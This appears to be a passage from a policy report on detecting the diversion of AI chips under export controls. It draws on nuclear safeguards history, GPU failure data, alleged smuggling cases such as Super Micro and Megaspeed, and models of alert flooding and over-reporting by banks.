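The US National Academies have concluded that safeguards like the IAEA's "should be able to detect any significant diversion". Miller calculated only what the accounts could reveal, and safeguards also include seals, cameras and inspections, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. Kuperman and colleagues accept that seals and cameras help, but say these cannot cover all the pipes, valves, pumps and tanks of a reprocessing plant. Miller's result follows from simple arithmetic, so the case against relying on annual accounts at large plants is strong. It is harder to judge how well the other measures make up for the weakness of the accounts.

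Inspectors could detect more losses by accepting more false alarms. Lyman argued for this in 2005, comparing it to the tighter airport security that travelers accepted after the September 11 attacks. The 2014 paper, which Lyman co-wrote, warns that operators who face too many false alarms may ignore them or even switch off the equipment. At a plant like Rokkasho, the gain would also be tiny. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent of lawful years would raise the chance of detecting an 8-kilogram loss from 6 to 23 percent, but nearly all of that increase would come from alarms that would have happened without any theft.

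Even an innocent explanation can be expensive to confirm. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, MUF had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994, according to Lyman. Much of the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but measurements of it there had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or some 10 kilograms, so even if all 69 kilograms were in the equipment, inspectors could not rule out the diversion of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes that held the equipment and recover the plutonium. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million and more than two years on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in 1996 that MUF was below 10 kilograms.

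### The missing uranium at Apollo

The best-known dispute over missing nuclear material began in 1965 in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel there from highly enriched uranium that it leased from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency then in charge of nuclear materials. A routine AEC inventory found a shortage. In *The NUMEC Affair*, Mattson presents the declassified record and argues that the evidence of diversion is strong but not conclusive.

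An AEC audit concluded that 178 kilograms of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. Known process losses could explain about 84 kilograms, but the other 94, nearly four significant quantities, were unexplained. By the end of 1966 the total missing had risen to about 260 kilograms, or 1.2 percent of all the uranium-235 the plant had received. That is four times the standard deviation the IAEA later expected at uranium fuel plants, so random measurement error is unlikely to explain it. Lasting measurement bias, unrecorded process losses and theft all remained possible.

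NUMEC blamed process losses. Charles Keller, who led the AEC's outside oversight of the plant's uranium accounts, largely agreed. He told the FBI in 1979 that the probable causes were sloppy operations, missing records and improper sampling, and that removing even 50 kilograms would have required extensive collusion. But he added that he would choose a sloppy plant if he were planning a theft. NRC staff later concluded that removing the uranium would have been fairly easy. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him.

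The rival explanation is that the uranium went to Israel's nuclear weapons program. The most important evidence is environmental samples that the CIA reportedly took near Dimona, the site of Israel's nuclear complex. Mattson writes that they contained uranium enriched to 97.7 percent. The United States made uranium of that grade only at Portsmouth, Ohio, and only for naval reactor fuel, which NUMEC processed. The uranium the United States had lawfully sent to Israel was enriched to 93 percent.

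If the reported grade is right, lawful exports cannot explain the samples. But the CIA has not released the laboratory results, and the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that investigators had acknowledged no meaningful correlation between the samples and NUMEC's uranium. Mattson rejects Hersh's account. A former employee told the FBI in 1980 that in 1965 he had seen workers load what looked like uranium canisters onto a truck, with shipping papers for Israel, but nobody has published proof of what the canisters held.

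The official inquiries left the question open. In 1966 the AEC held that it had no evidence of diversion but could not rule it out. The FBI interviewed Shapiro that June about his ties to Israel but did not ask about the missing uranium. It investigated him again in 1968 at the CIA's request, stopped in 1969, and began a criminal investigation in 1976. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Carter in 1977 that one was left with a "personal judgment".

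The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, could not say in 1978 whether a diversion had occurred. *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes how the CIA and FBI had repeatedly denied the GAO documents. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner who has studied the case with Mattson, told FAS that the circumstantial evidence supports the conclusion that the uranium ended up in Israel.

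Taking the plant apart did not show whether uranium had been stolen either. By 1982 the total shortage for 1957 to 1978 was 463 kilograms. Cleanup crews had recovered 95 kilograms, and the owner estimated that another 31 were in the walls and floors. Some of the missing uranium had therefore been lost in processing, but these two amounts made up only about a quarter of the shortage. The rest could have left the plant years earlier, either as waste or through theft. A later government report put the losses at 269 kilograms up to 1968 and only 76 kilograms after that. The drop could mean that a theft had ended, or that the plant had become tidier or handled less of this uranium.

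The accounts could not show which explanation was right, because either would leave a shortage of the same size. The AEC had also designed its system for honest companies, which would pay for whatever they lost, as NUMEC did. Its own staff warned in 1966 that such a system might not reveal deliberate diversion. By the time the auditors arrived, they had eight years of operations to reconstruct from poor records. Keller told the FBI there was "absolutely no way to say how or where it went".

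### Where chips differ from uranium

AI chips are countable items, so their MUF should be zero. If a complete, honest count comes up 50 chips short, measurement error cannot explain the shortfall. Miller's result for Rokkasho does not apply to chips, because counting errors need not grow with the number of chips. Chips can also be easier to trace after a diversion. The serial number of a chip found in China would show who had bought it, provided that the number was genuine and the sales records were complete, whereas investigators needed laboratory analysis to argue that uranium near Dimona came from Ohio.

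But a ping-based system counts replies rather than chips. A chip that does not reply is probably still in the building, like the plutonium inside the equipment at Tokai, but nobody has confirmed this. In this respect, a ping is more like a seal or a surveillance camera than like a material balance. The IAEA cautions that an anomaly from a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that someone has removed material, and it resolves such anomalies by verifying the material itself.

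Verifying a chip should be far cheaper than verifying plutonium, because an inspector can look for a server in its rack and test it without dismantling a radioactive plant. Access is the bigger problem. IAEA inspectors work under agreements with governments, at declared sites where operators must keep records of what is there. BIS can't count on having either the access or the records. The IAEA can also pursue an unresolved discrepancy with a government for years, as it did with Tokai, whereas a shell company that bought chips may no longer exist.

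Inspectors can be deceived even about items they can count. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection and using dummy fuel assemblies, the nuclear counterpart of the alleged replica servers.

Chips also have no equivalent of the significant quantity. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, so inspectors can estimate their chance of detecting the loss of that amount. Experts dispute the figure, and Cochran would cut it to about an eighth of its current value. Computing power has no such obvious minimum, because every additional chip is useful. Regulators will have to decide how many diverted chips a tracking system must be able to detect, and over what period, before anyone can judge whether it detects enough.

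## Diversion disguised as outages, repairs and relocations

When a chip goes silent, its owner will usually tell an investigator that the site has had an outage, the chip has failed, it is moving to another approved site, or it is in storage. Each of these explanations is often true. But an investigator can test them without first deciding whether the owner is honest, because each implies something about how many chips should be missing, how long they should be away, and who else should have a record of the event.

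Most of the useful public figures on genuine failures come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with more than a thousand Nvidia GPUs.

### Site outages

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports eight system-wide outages at Delta in 855 days, or three to four a year. Network problems caused three of them, file-system errors two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply one; faulty GPUs caused none.

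One GPU error at Delta put a server out of service for 23 hours, and a restart could take up to 48 hours, partly because staff let other jobs on the server finish first. In May 2022, while Delta was still in testing, a single GPU stayed in an error state for 17 days because no monitoring prompted anyone to reset it. A real three-week outage of a whole data center, however, would lead to customer complaints and a repair bill.

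An outage affects everything that depends on the failed equipment. If a power feed fails, all the chips on it should stop responding together and return at about the same time. If 50 chips disappear while others on the same feed keep responding, a site outage cannot be the cause. A server fault might be, but then the missing chips should make up whole servers. Delta's staff restart an entire server even when only one GPU has a problem, which takes four or eight chips offline at once in most of its A100 machines.

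A real outage also leaves many records. Delta announced its outages in public status updates, and its computers logged errors, the start and end of every job, and the state of each GPU once a minute. The owner controls most of these records and could alter them, so an investigator would do better to ask the electricity supplier, the network carrier or other tenants in the building. Electricity meter readings can distinguish a power cut from a network failure. The chips stop responding to a landmark server in both cases, but the site's consumption drops in a power cut, while in a network failure the chips keep using power.

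The power meter is useful only for detecting large losses of chips. If every chip at a 10,000-chip site accounts for the same amount of power, including its share of the server and cooling, fifty missing chips would reduce the site's load by half a percent, which nobody would notice.

An outage can explain why any number of chips have gone silent, but only for a few days. Since diverted chips stay missing, the owner soon has to offer another explanation, perhaps that a power surge destroyed them. An investigator should treat that as a new claim and test it against the chips' failure rate.

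### Failed and returned chips

A failed chip may never come back, so a long absence is not evidence against a claim that it failed. An investigator can instead check whether the number of claimed failures is plausible.

The replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite is based on only six replaced chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delta's staff replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because they would not start up, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory errors that the chips could not repair. The GPUs' combined time in service was about 1,340 years, so six replacements is a rate of 0.45 percent a year.

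At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would average 45 replacements a year. If chips fail independently, the standard deviation is √45, or about 6.7, so 70 replacements would be 3.7 standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would produce that many or more about once in 3,000 years.

This looks like a powerful test, but six replacements are too few to establish the rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.97 percent a year. Depending on which rate the enforcer assumes, 70 replacements can look like proof of fraud or like an unusually good year:

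| Assumed replacement rate | Expected replacements a year, 10,000 chips | How 70 replacements would look |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval, 0.16% | 16 | 13 standard deviations too many |
| Delta's A100s only, 0.36% | 36 | 5.6 too many |
| All of Delta, 0.45% | 45 | 3.7 too many |
| Delta's H100s only, 0.82% | 82 | 1.4 too few |
| High end of the interval, 0.97% | 97 | 2.8 too few |

An enforcer with only Delta's data would have to allow for this uncertainty by using a standard deviation of about 19.5 instead of 6.7. Seventy replacements would then be only 1.3 standard deviations above the average, which would not justify an accusation.

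Other sites may also differ from Delta. Its GPUs are liquid-cooled, run at an average of about 40 degrees Celsius, and are busy only about half the time. Its H100s are each combined in a module with another Nvidia processor, which Cui and colleagues warn may affect their reliability. The count of six also leaves out the testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced hardware extensively. A new data center could therefore have far more than 45 replacements in its first year without any theft.

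Chips may fail more often in commercial AI training. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a 10,000-chip site would need about 900 replacements a year if every fault required a new chip, 20 times the figure from Delta. The actual number would be lower because some faults don't require a replacement.

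Error rates can also differ greatly between two chip models in the same building. Delta's A100s had 3,857 errors in a small control processor on the GPU, or about 3.5 per chip per year, and nearly all of them left the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The H100s had only three such errors, a rate nearly 300 times lower. The A100 figure includes repeated errors on the same chip, but the gap is still large enough that an enforcer would need a separate rate for each model.

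A site's own replacement history is a better guide than Delta's. If a 10,000-chip site had averaged 45 replacements a year for three years, a year with 70 would be 3.2 standard deviations above that average, even allowing for the uncertainty in it. An owner who had been diverting chips from the start would have an inflated average, so the enforcer should also compare the site with others that have chips of the same model and age.

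The investigator can then check particular chips. A failing chip usually leaves error messages in the server's logs, although one that won't start may leave few. If the owner says the chip was returned, but the manufacturer or repair company never received one with that serial number, the explanation fails. It also fails if the serial number turns up on a working chip somewhere else. A replacement should begin to respond from the same server after staff have tested it. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* describes how the company puts repaired systems through the same stress tests as new ones. A rule that automatically closed every alert marked "repair" would skip all of these checks.

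False repair claims could not hide smuggling on the scale researchers estimate. Suppose the enforcer has only Delta's data and accepts false alarms at 5 percent of lawful sites a year. The alarm threshold would be 32 replacements above the average, so a site that diverted 32 chips a year would have about an even chance of raising an alarm. The estimate Tavenner quotes comes to about 225,000 chips a year. To hide that many at 32 per site, smugglers would need about 7,000 such sites, with 70 million chips in total. False repair claims could hide a steady supply of chips for a small laboratory, but not for a large data center.

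### Authorized relocations

Moving chips to another approved site is the easiest of the four explanations to confirm, because the chips should start responding from the new site. The silence should last as long as it takes to pack, ship and reinstall them, so the investigator can use the owner's schedule to set a date after which a move no longer explains it. The owner should also have obtained approval before the silence began, since a request made only after an alert does little to explain it. There seems to be no public figure for how often operators move AI servers.

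Moving chips leaves records with several companies. Avellar and Grunewald list the air waybill or bill of lading, the carrier's tracking data, and the receiving warehouse's reports and inventory logs. They warn that documents can be forged and expect document checks alone to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. An investigator should therefore get the records directly from the carrier and the warehouse rather than from the owner.

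The destination must also have room and electricity for the chips, which limits how many a claimed move can cover. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that after the US government began to investigate Megaspeed, the landlord of the company's Malaysian site ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of its power capacity to another cloud provider. A tenant in that position, guilty or innocent, would have to move its servers or store them. At the illustrative 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 68.4 megawatts could run about 45,600 chips. To run that many elsewhere, someone would have to arrange the same amount of power at another site. The new landlord and the electricity supplier would both know about the arrangement, and neither would have an obvious reason to lie.

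### Storage and offline use

Storage is the hardest explanation to disprove from a distance. It can cover thousands of chips at once and last indefinitely, and it may be true. As with relocations, there seem to be no public figures on how often owners store chips or for how long.

An investigator should first ask whether the chips are unplugged or just idle, because an idle chip that is switched on can still respond to a ping. When Delta's H100s were new, they were busy only about 20 percent of the time and some received no work at all, but they were switched on. So an owner who says "we haven't started using them yet" hasn't explained why the chips aren't responding.

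Chips that really are in storage should appear in warehouse receipts, rental contracts and insurance policies. There should also be a plan for installing them, with a lease and a supply of power. The storage explanation fails if the warehouse is too small or the boxes contain something else. Avellar and Grunewald note that even an inspector without exact records can become suspicious if a building could not hold the number of chips that should be there. They suggest powering up a chip and having it prove its identity with its cryptographic key, because serial numbers can be forged.

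Storage is also expensive. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million. If they have a useful life of five years, each year in a warehouse wastes $60 million. A company might accept that loss once because a new building was late, but that explanation is much harder to believe if the company keeps ordering more chips while the earlier ones are still in their boxes.

The Megaspeed case shows that a large gap has few innocent explanations. Nvidia's count at the company's sites found about 50,000 fewer GPUs than the 136,000 Megaspeed had imported. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. At Delta's replacement rate, a fleet of that size would have about 600 failures a year, or 1,300 at the high end of the interval, which is far too few to explain the gap. An outage would not have hidden chips from a count made on site. The remaining innocent explanations are a very large relocation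 or about $1.5 billion of hardware in storage, and either would be easy to prove if it were true.

### Replica servers in the Super Micro case

The Super Micro case, the best documented attempt to make missing equipment look present, relied on a claim that the equipment was in storage. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, then had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went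 there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Chang then arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-center space for everything it was buying. If the allegation is true, the conspirators knew that a company can only plausibly claim to store as many servers as it has space for, and they forged the leases to hide that Company-1 had too little.

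Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of the replica servers in the warehouses where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Some of the replicas were on display for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker relabeling the replicas and their boxes. The Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say that it succeeded.

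Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, and reports that the indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

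On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Shao allegedly worked on behalf of Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Prosecutors say he financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). The two largest cases on Epoch AI's list may therefore overlap, and adding up the known cases would count any shared servers twice.

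The case is good evidence that smugglers will pay for concealment when enough money is at stake, so enforcers should not assume that a disguise is too much trouble. Nobody has published what the replicas cost, but even 5,000 of them at an illustrative $1,000 each would have cost $5 million, or 0.2 percent of what Company-1 spent on servers.

The alleged scheme is much weaker evidence about tracking alerts. The replicas were meant to deceive people who looked at boxes and labels, and the allegations don't describe anyone imitating an outage or a repair to satisfy a tracking system. A non-working replica could not have answered a ping. A tracking system would have exposed the scheme if the servers were supposed to be running, but probably not if Company-1 could keep saying they were still in their boxes.

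### Which smuggling routes need a disguise

Many smugglers may never have to explain why a chip has stopped responding. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

The smallest route runs through Chinese universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted chips from sellers without the proper credentials between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the chips were often hidden in large mixed orders, which makes them harder for US regulators to notice. Mixed orders can hide chips from people who read contracts, but not from a tracking system. If the chips had come from approved data centers, someone there would have had to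 explain the loss, but a few large sites could have passed off 56 chips as failures.

C4ADS found 50 shipments on another route, through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, which would buy about 450 chips at the price the universities paid, or nine per shipment. Chips diverted in transit have never responded to a ping, so they would raise an alert only if the enforcer knew where they were supposed to go and set a date by which they had to come online. Even then, only one of the four explanations would fit, a claim of late delivery or storage. Oreskovic reports that Jensen Huang told the Senate that diversion probably happens at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". If so, Nvidia may not know which site should be responding.

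Some chips are already outside the legal supply chain when they leave the United States. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors allege that two men used a fake real-estate company in Tampa as a front, and that the scheme sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The Wire China reports that in another case, a buyer named Hsu falsely told Lenovo that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. After BIS agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta, Hsu allegedly turned to warehouses near New York, where workers relabeled the chips with a fake company name. A system that registers chips only when a licensed exporter ships them might have no approved foreign site on record for chips like these, and therefore nothing to trigger an alert.

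The four explanations would matter most for C4ADS's remaining route, through companies with opaque ownership. A company that runs real data centers has to account for the chips that are not in them, month after month, to suppliers and landlords as well as governments. C4ADS's example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. That figure is not comparable with the other two because it covers all of the company's imports, not just chips that may have gone to China. C4ADS also counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available records, and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total. Outages are too short and failures too rare to explain gaps of tens of thousands of chips, so investigators should look hardest at claims of storage and relocation, which only a visit or a response from the chip itself can settle.

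## Overloading investigators with decoy alerts

A visit can settle whether missing chips are in storage, but an agency can make only so many visits. A smuggler could exploit that limit with decoy alerts, which are alerts caused on purpose to use up investigators' time or hide another alert. Sending many decoys at once, called flooding, leaves the alert for a diverted chip in the queue and as suspicious as before, but makes investigators less likely to get to it.

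### How many decoys it takes

Suppose, for illustration, that a tracking system raises 1,000 alerts in a month and the enforcer has time to investigate 100 of them, chosen at random. Each alert has a 10 percent chance of examination. A smuggler has caused 20 of the alerts, and an investigator who examines any one of those will discover the diversion. The chance that the enforcer catches the smuggler at least once is approximately:

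1 − (1 − C / (A + D))^s

Here C is the number of investigations, A the number of alerts without a flood, D the number of decoys and s the number of alerts from diverted chips. With no decoys, the chance is 0.88. A thousand decoys double the queue and lower the chance to 0.64. The smuggler would need about 18,000 decoys to reduce it to 0.10.

| Decoy alerts (illustrative) | Total alerts | Chance of catching the smuggler, 100 investigations | Chance of catching the smuggler, 10 investigations |
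|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 18,000 | 19,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A shortage of investigators helps the smuggler more than a thousand decoys do. An agency that can manage only ten investigations a month will probably miss the diversion even without decoys, and about 900 decoys would lower its chance of catching the smuggler to 0.10. Poor investigations also help the smuggler. If investigators recognize a diversion only half the time, the chance of catching the smuggler with 100 investigations and no decoys is 0.64, as low as a thousand decoys would bring it.

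### Why chips make expensive decoys

Alert floods began in computer security, where decoys take almost no effort to produce. Intrusion detection systems watch network traffic for patterns that match known attacks. By the early 2000s, attackers had automated tools that produced harmless traffic matching those patterns, as *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes. The floods worked because the channel between a detector and its human operator has a fixed capacity. One defense, which *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) builds on, is to prioritize alerts that fit together as steps in a plausible attack.

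Later work studies attacks that target the operator's attention. *RADAMS* (2021) notes that feints take fewer resources to create than real attacks because they only have to trigger an alert. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu, 2021) presents a model in which operators face the least risk when they deliberately ignore some alerts.

Each decoy alert in a chip-tracking system requires a registered chip to stop responding. At an illustrative price of $30,000 and a useful life of five years, a chip loses about $16 of value for each day it is offline. If the alarm threshold is one day of silence, 18,000 decoys would cost around $300,000, or half the value of the 20 diverted chips. With a 30-day threshold, they would cost almost $9 million. The smuggler would also need control of 18,000 chips, worth $540 million, or help from other owners, any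 of whom could later talk to prosecutors.

A flood of decoys is also easy to see. In the illustrative fleet of 100,000 chips, a thousand decoys in one month would put the alert total 6.7 standard deviations above its average, even allowing for shared outages, which make the count vary most. Investigators would then have a date and a list of owners to question, though the surge would not prove diversion.

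Grouping alerts removes much of the decoys' remaining effect. Suppose one owner switches off 1,000 chips on the same day to protect a smuggler whose 20 alerts are elsewhere in the queue. If the enforcer treats those 1,000 alerts as a single case and keeps the others separate, the queue grows from 1,000 to 1,001 and the chance of catching the smuggler stays at 0.88. If the decoys came from 100 owners, the chance would still be 0.85.

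Grouping alerts can backfire if the diverted chips belong to the same owner as the decoys. An enforcer who made one check per case would then have only a 20 in 1,020 chance of finding a diverted chip. Larger cases need more checks, but making 100 checks in this one, which would find at least one diverted chip with probability 0.87, would use up the whole month's capacity. Waiting takes fewer checks, because the owner has to bring the decoys back online to earn anything from them, and the diverted chips will still be missing when the decoys return.

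There seems to be no public case of smugglers using decoy alerts against chip enforcement. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes methods that include relabeling goods and using companies that appeared legitimate. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that smugglers declared the servers as electric components. These methods avoid attention, whereas a flood of decoy alerts would attract it. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that smugglers would not try flooding, because they have not yet faced a mandatory tracking system.

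### Floods that nobody planned

Accidents may also flood investigators with alerts, at no cost to the smuggler. If a regional power failure stopped 18,000 lawful chips from reporting, it would fill the queue as effectively as 18,000 decoys, and the smuggler would need no accomplices. A faulty firmware update could do the same across several countries. Grouping the alerts by region or software version would shrink this kind of flood too, and most of the chips would soon start reporting again. The smuggler would gain only days of cover, but that may be enough time for a shell company to disappear.

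Reporting laws can also cause floods of reports, and these last much longer. Banks in many countries must report transactions they suspect of involving criminal money. In Germany the reports go to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), which analyzes them and passes the important ones to law enforcement. The threshold is very low. According to White & Case's *“Unsubstantiated” suspicious transaction reports*, a bank needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion and is not supposed to investigate the facts itself. Freshfields' *Germany raids its own financial intelligence authority* describes the result as a barely manageable flood and says that a bank in doubt is usually better off filing a report.

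The FIU has repeatedly fallen behind. By May 2020 it had 282,584 reports in what it called an information pool, according to the BfDI, Germany's data protection commissioner. The FIU had judged some to be of no substantial value and had not processed others. It later admitted to a backlog of 101,000 unreviewed reports. Vedrenne reports in *Amid Deep Skepticism, German Officials Claim Success Against STR Backlog* that officials cut this to under 38,000 in little more than a month by reassigning 120 employees. An agency with staff to reassign can therefore recover from a surge of reports, though perhaps too late to stop a shipment of diverted chips.

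The latest German figures are harder to interpret. Filings rose by 41 percent in 2025 to 374,693, according to *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany* (Boffa, 2026). The FIU sent the authorities 67,024 analyses that year, down from 87,731, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*. That is about one analysis for every 5.6 filings, compared with one for every three the year before. This could indicate overload, but the FIU says it is concentrating on riskier and more complex cases. It also blocked suspicious transactions in 106 cases, up from 50, so it was still finding urgent ones.

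### The "crying wolf" model

The economist Előd Takáts explained how penalties can produce such floods. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that has some evidence about whether a transfer is criminal but can never be sure. The government fines the bank if it prosecutes a launderer whose transfer the bank failed to report. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer. The bank therefore files a report whenever:

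probability of laundering × probability that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

As the fine rises, the bank reports transfers that are less and less suspicious. Eventually it reports every transfer, so the reports don't help the government decide which ones to investigate.

The same model can describe a company that has to report suspected chip diversion. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of its chips have gone silent and 20 of those are diverted. As in Takáts's model, the company has to review a chip before it can report it. A review costs $100 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Reviews of all 1,000 chips would flag 116, of which 18 are diverted, and clear 884, of which two are diverted. A report costs $500, and BIS uncovers 20 percent of unreported diversions. The company's best policy then depends on the fine for each diversion it fails to report:

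- Below about $44,000, the company saves money by skipping the reviews and risking the fines.
- Between $44,000 and $1.1 million, it reviews every chip and reports the 116 that it flags.
- Above $1.1 million, it reports all 1,000, because even a two-in-884 risk now costs more than a report.

If BIS can investigate 100 reports, it will find 15 or 16 diverted chips on average when the fine is in the middle range, but only two when the fine is so high that the company reports everything. BIS would find just as many by picking 100 silent chips at random, so the highest fines make the company pay for 1,000 reviews and 1,000 reports that are of no use to BIS.

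Takáts concludes from this that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. A government that takes a crime more seriously will investigate more, which already raises the expected penalty for staying silent. In the chip example, if BIS uncovered 40 percent of unreported diversions instead of 20 percent, over-reporting would begin at a fine of about $550,000.

### Evidence from banks

US data fit the model loosely. In 2002, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the agency that collects banks' reports, began fining companies for failing to file, and its fines rose from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* puts filings after the 2001 Patriot Act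 55 percent above the earlier trend. But Takáts found that prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN warned that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

But national totals can't show that the extra reports caused the fall in prosecutions. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 11 attacks, or launderers may have become more careful.

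The best measured evidence comes from Italy and goes against the model's more pessimistic prediction. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which regulators inspected 325. It compared each inspected bank, before and after its inspection, with similar uninspected banks. Inspected banks then filed about 18 percent more reports. Reports that the Italian authorities rated as high-risk and low-risk rose to a similar extent, whereas most of the additional reports should have been poor ones if the banks had been crying wolf. Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, such as a reprimand or a fine.

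The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), adds data on what investigators did with the reports and again finds that the useful ones increased. The 2019 results showed one sign of defensive behavior. After an inspection, the banks' own ratings of their reports shifted toward high risk, while the authorities' ratings of the same reports did not. The banks may have wanted to look more vigilant than they had become.

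The two sets of findings are compatible. In Takáts's model, a moderate penalty improves reporting and only an excessive one ruins it, and Italian banks may have been in the moderate range. The inspections were not random, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the banks. Even so, the Italian study deserves more weight than the American totals because it tracks individual banks and the quality of their reports. It gives regulators good reason to expect ordinary pressure on companies to bring in useful reports along with useless ones.

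### A duty to report diverted chips

The Chip Security Act's duty to report "credible information" requires judgment, as banks' duty to report suspicious activity does, so the same incentives to over-report would apply. Two features of chip tracking make over-reporting more likely than in banking.

Software could make filing a report almost free. If a report in the illustrative example cost $5 instead of $500, the company would report nothing at fines below about $26,000 and all 1,000 silent chips at fines above that. Once it had paid for the reviews, reporting even a cleared chip would cost less than the expected fine for leaving it out. No fine would then produce careful, selective reports. Thomson Reuters expects a similar problem in banking, with AI agents causing a surge in filings that adds more noise than useful intelligence.

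An exporter may also know very little about a chip that has changed hands several times. If its reviews were right only 60 percent of the time, a fine of about $186,000, rather than $1.1 million, would be enough to make it report everything. This further supports CSET's proposal to give the reporting job to a single body that knows where each chip should be.

Commercial pressure instead discourages reporting. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dirty Money*, found that US banks under more pressure to make profits adopted laxer reporting policies, which attracted criminal customers. A chip seller that reports a large buyer could lose the account, and a reseller in a crowded market might prefer not to examine its buyers closely. BIS could therefore get too many reports from cautious manufacturers and too few from the resellers whose reports it most needs. Inspecting resellers that rarely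 report would address the under-reporting directly, whereas raising fines for everyone would make the over-reporting worse.

Takáts's main remedy for reports that are too easy to file is a fee for each one, which the government could return to the industry as a whole so that companies lose nothing on average. A fee might discourage small resellers from reporting at all. Requiring companies to briefly describe what they checked would also make reports take more effort to file, and it would give investigators information they could use. Takáts also suggests a period without fines for companies that report well. Regulators can penalize empty reports too. Comsure's *Regulated firm sanctioned for filing too many non suspicious SARs* describes how the German financial regulator used a company's "unsubstantiated" reports as evidence against it.

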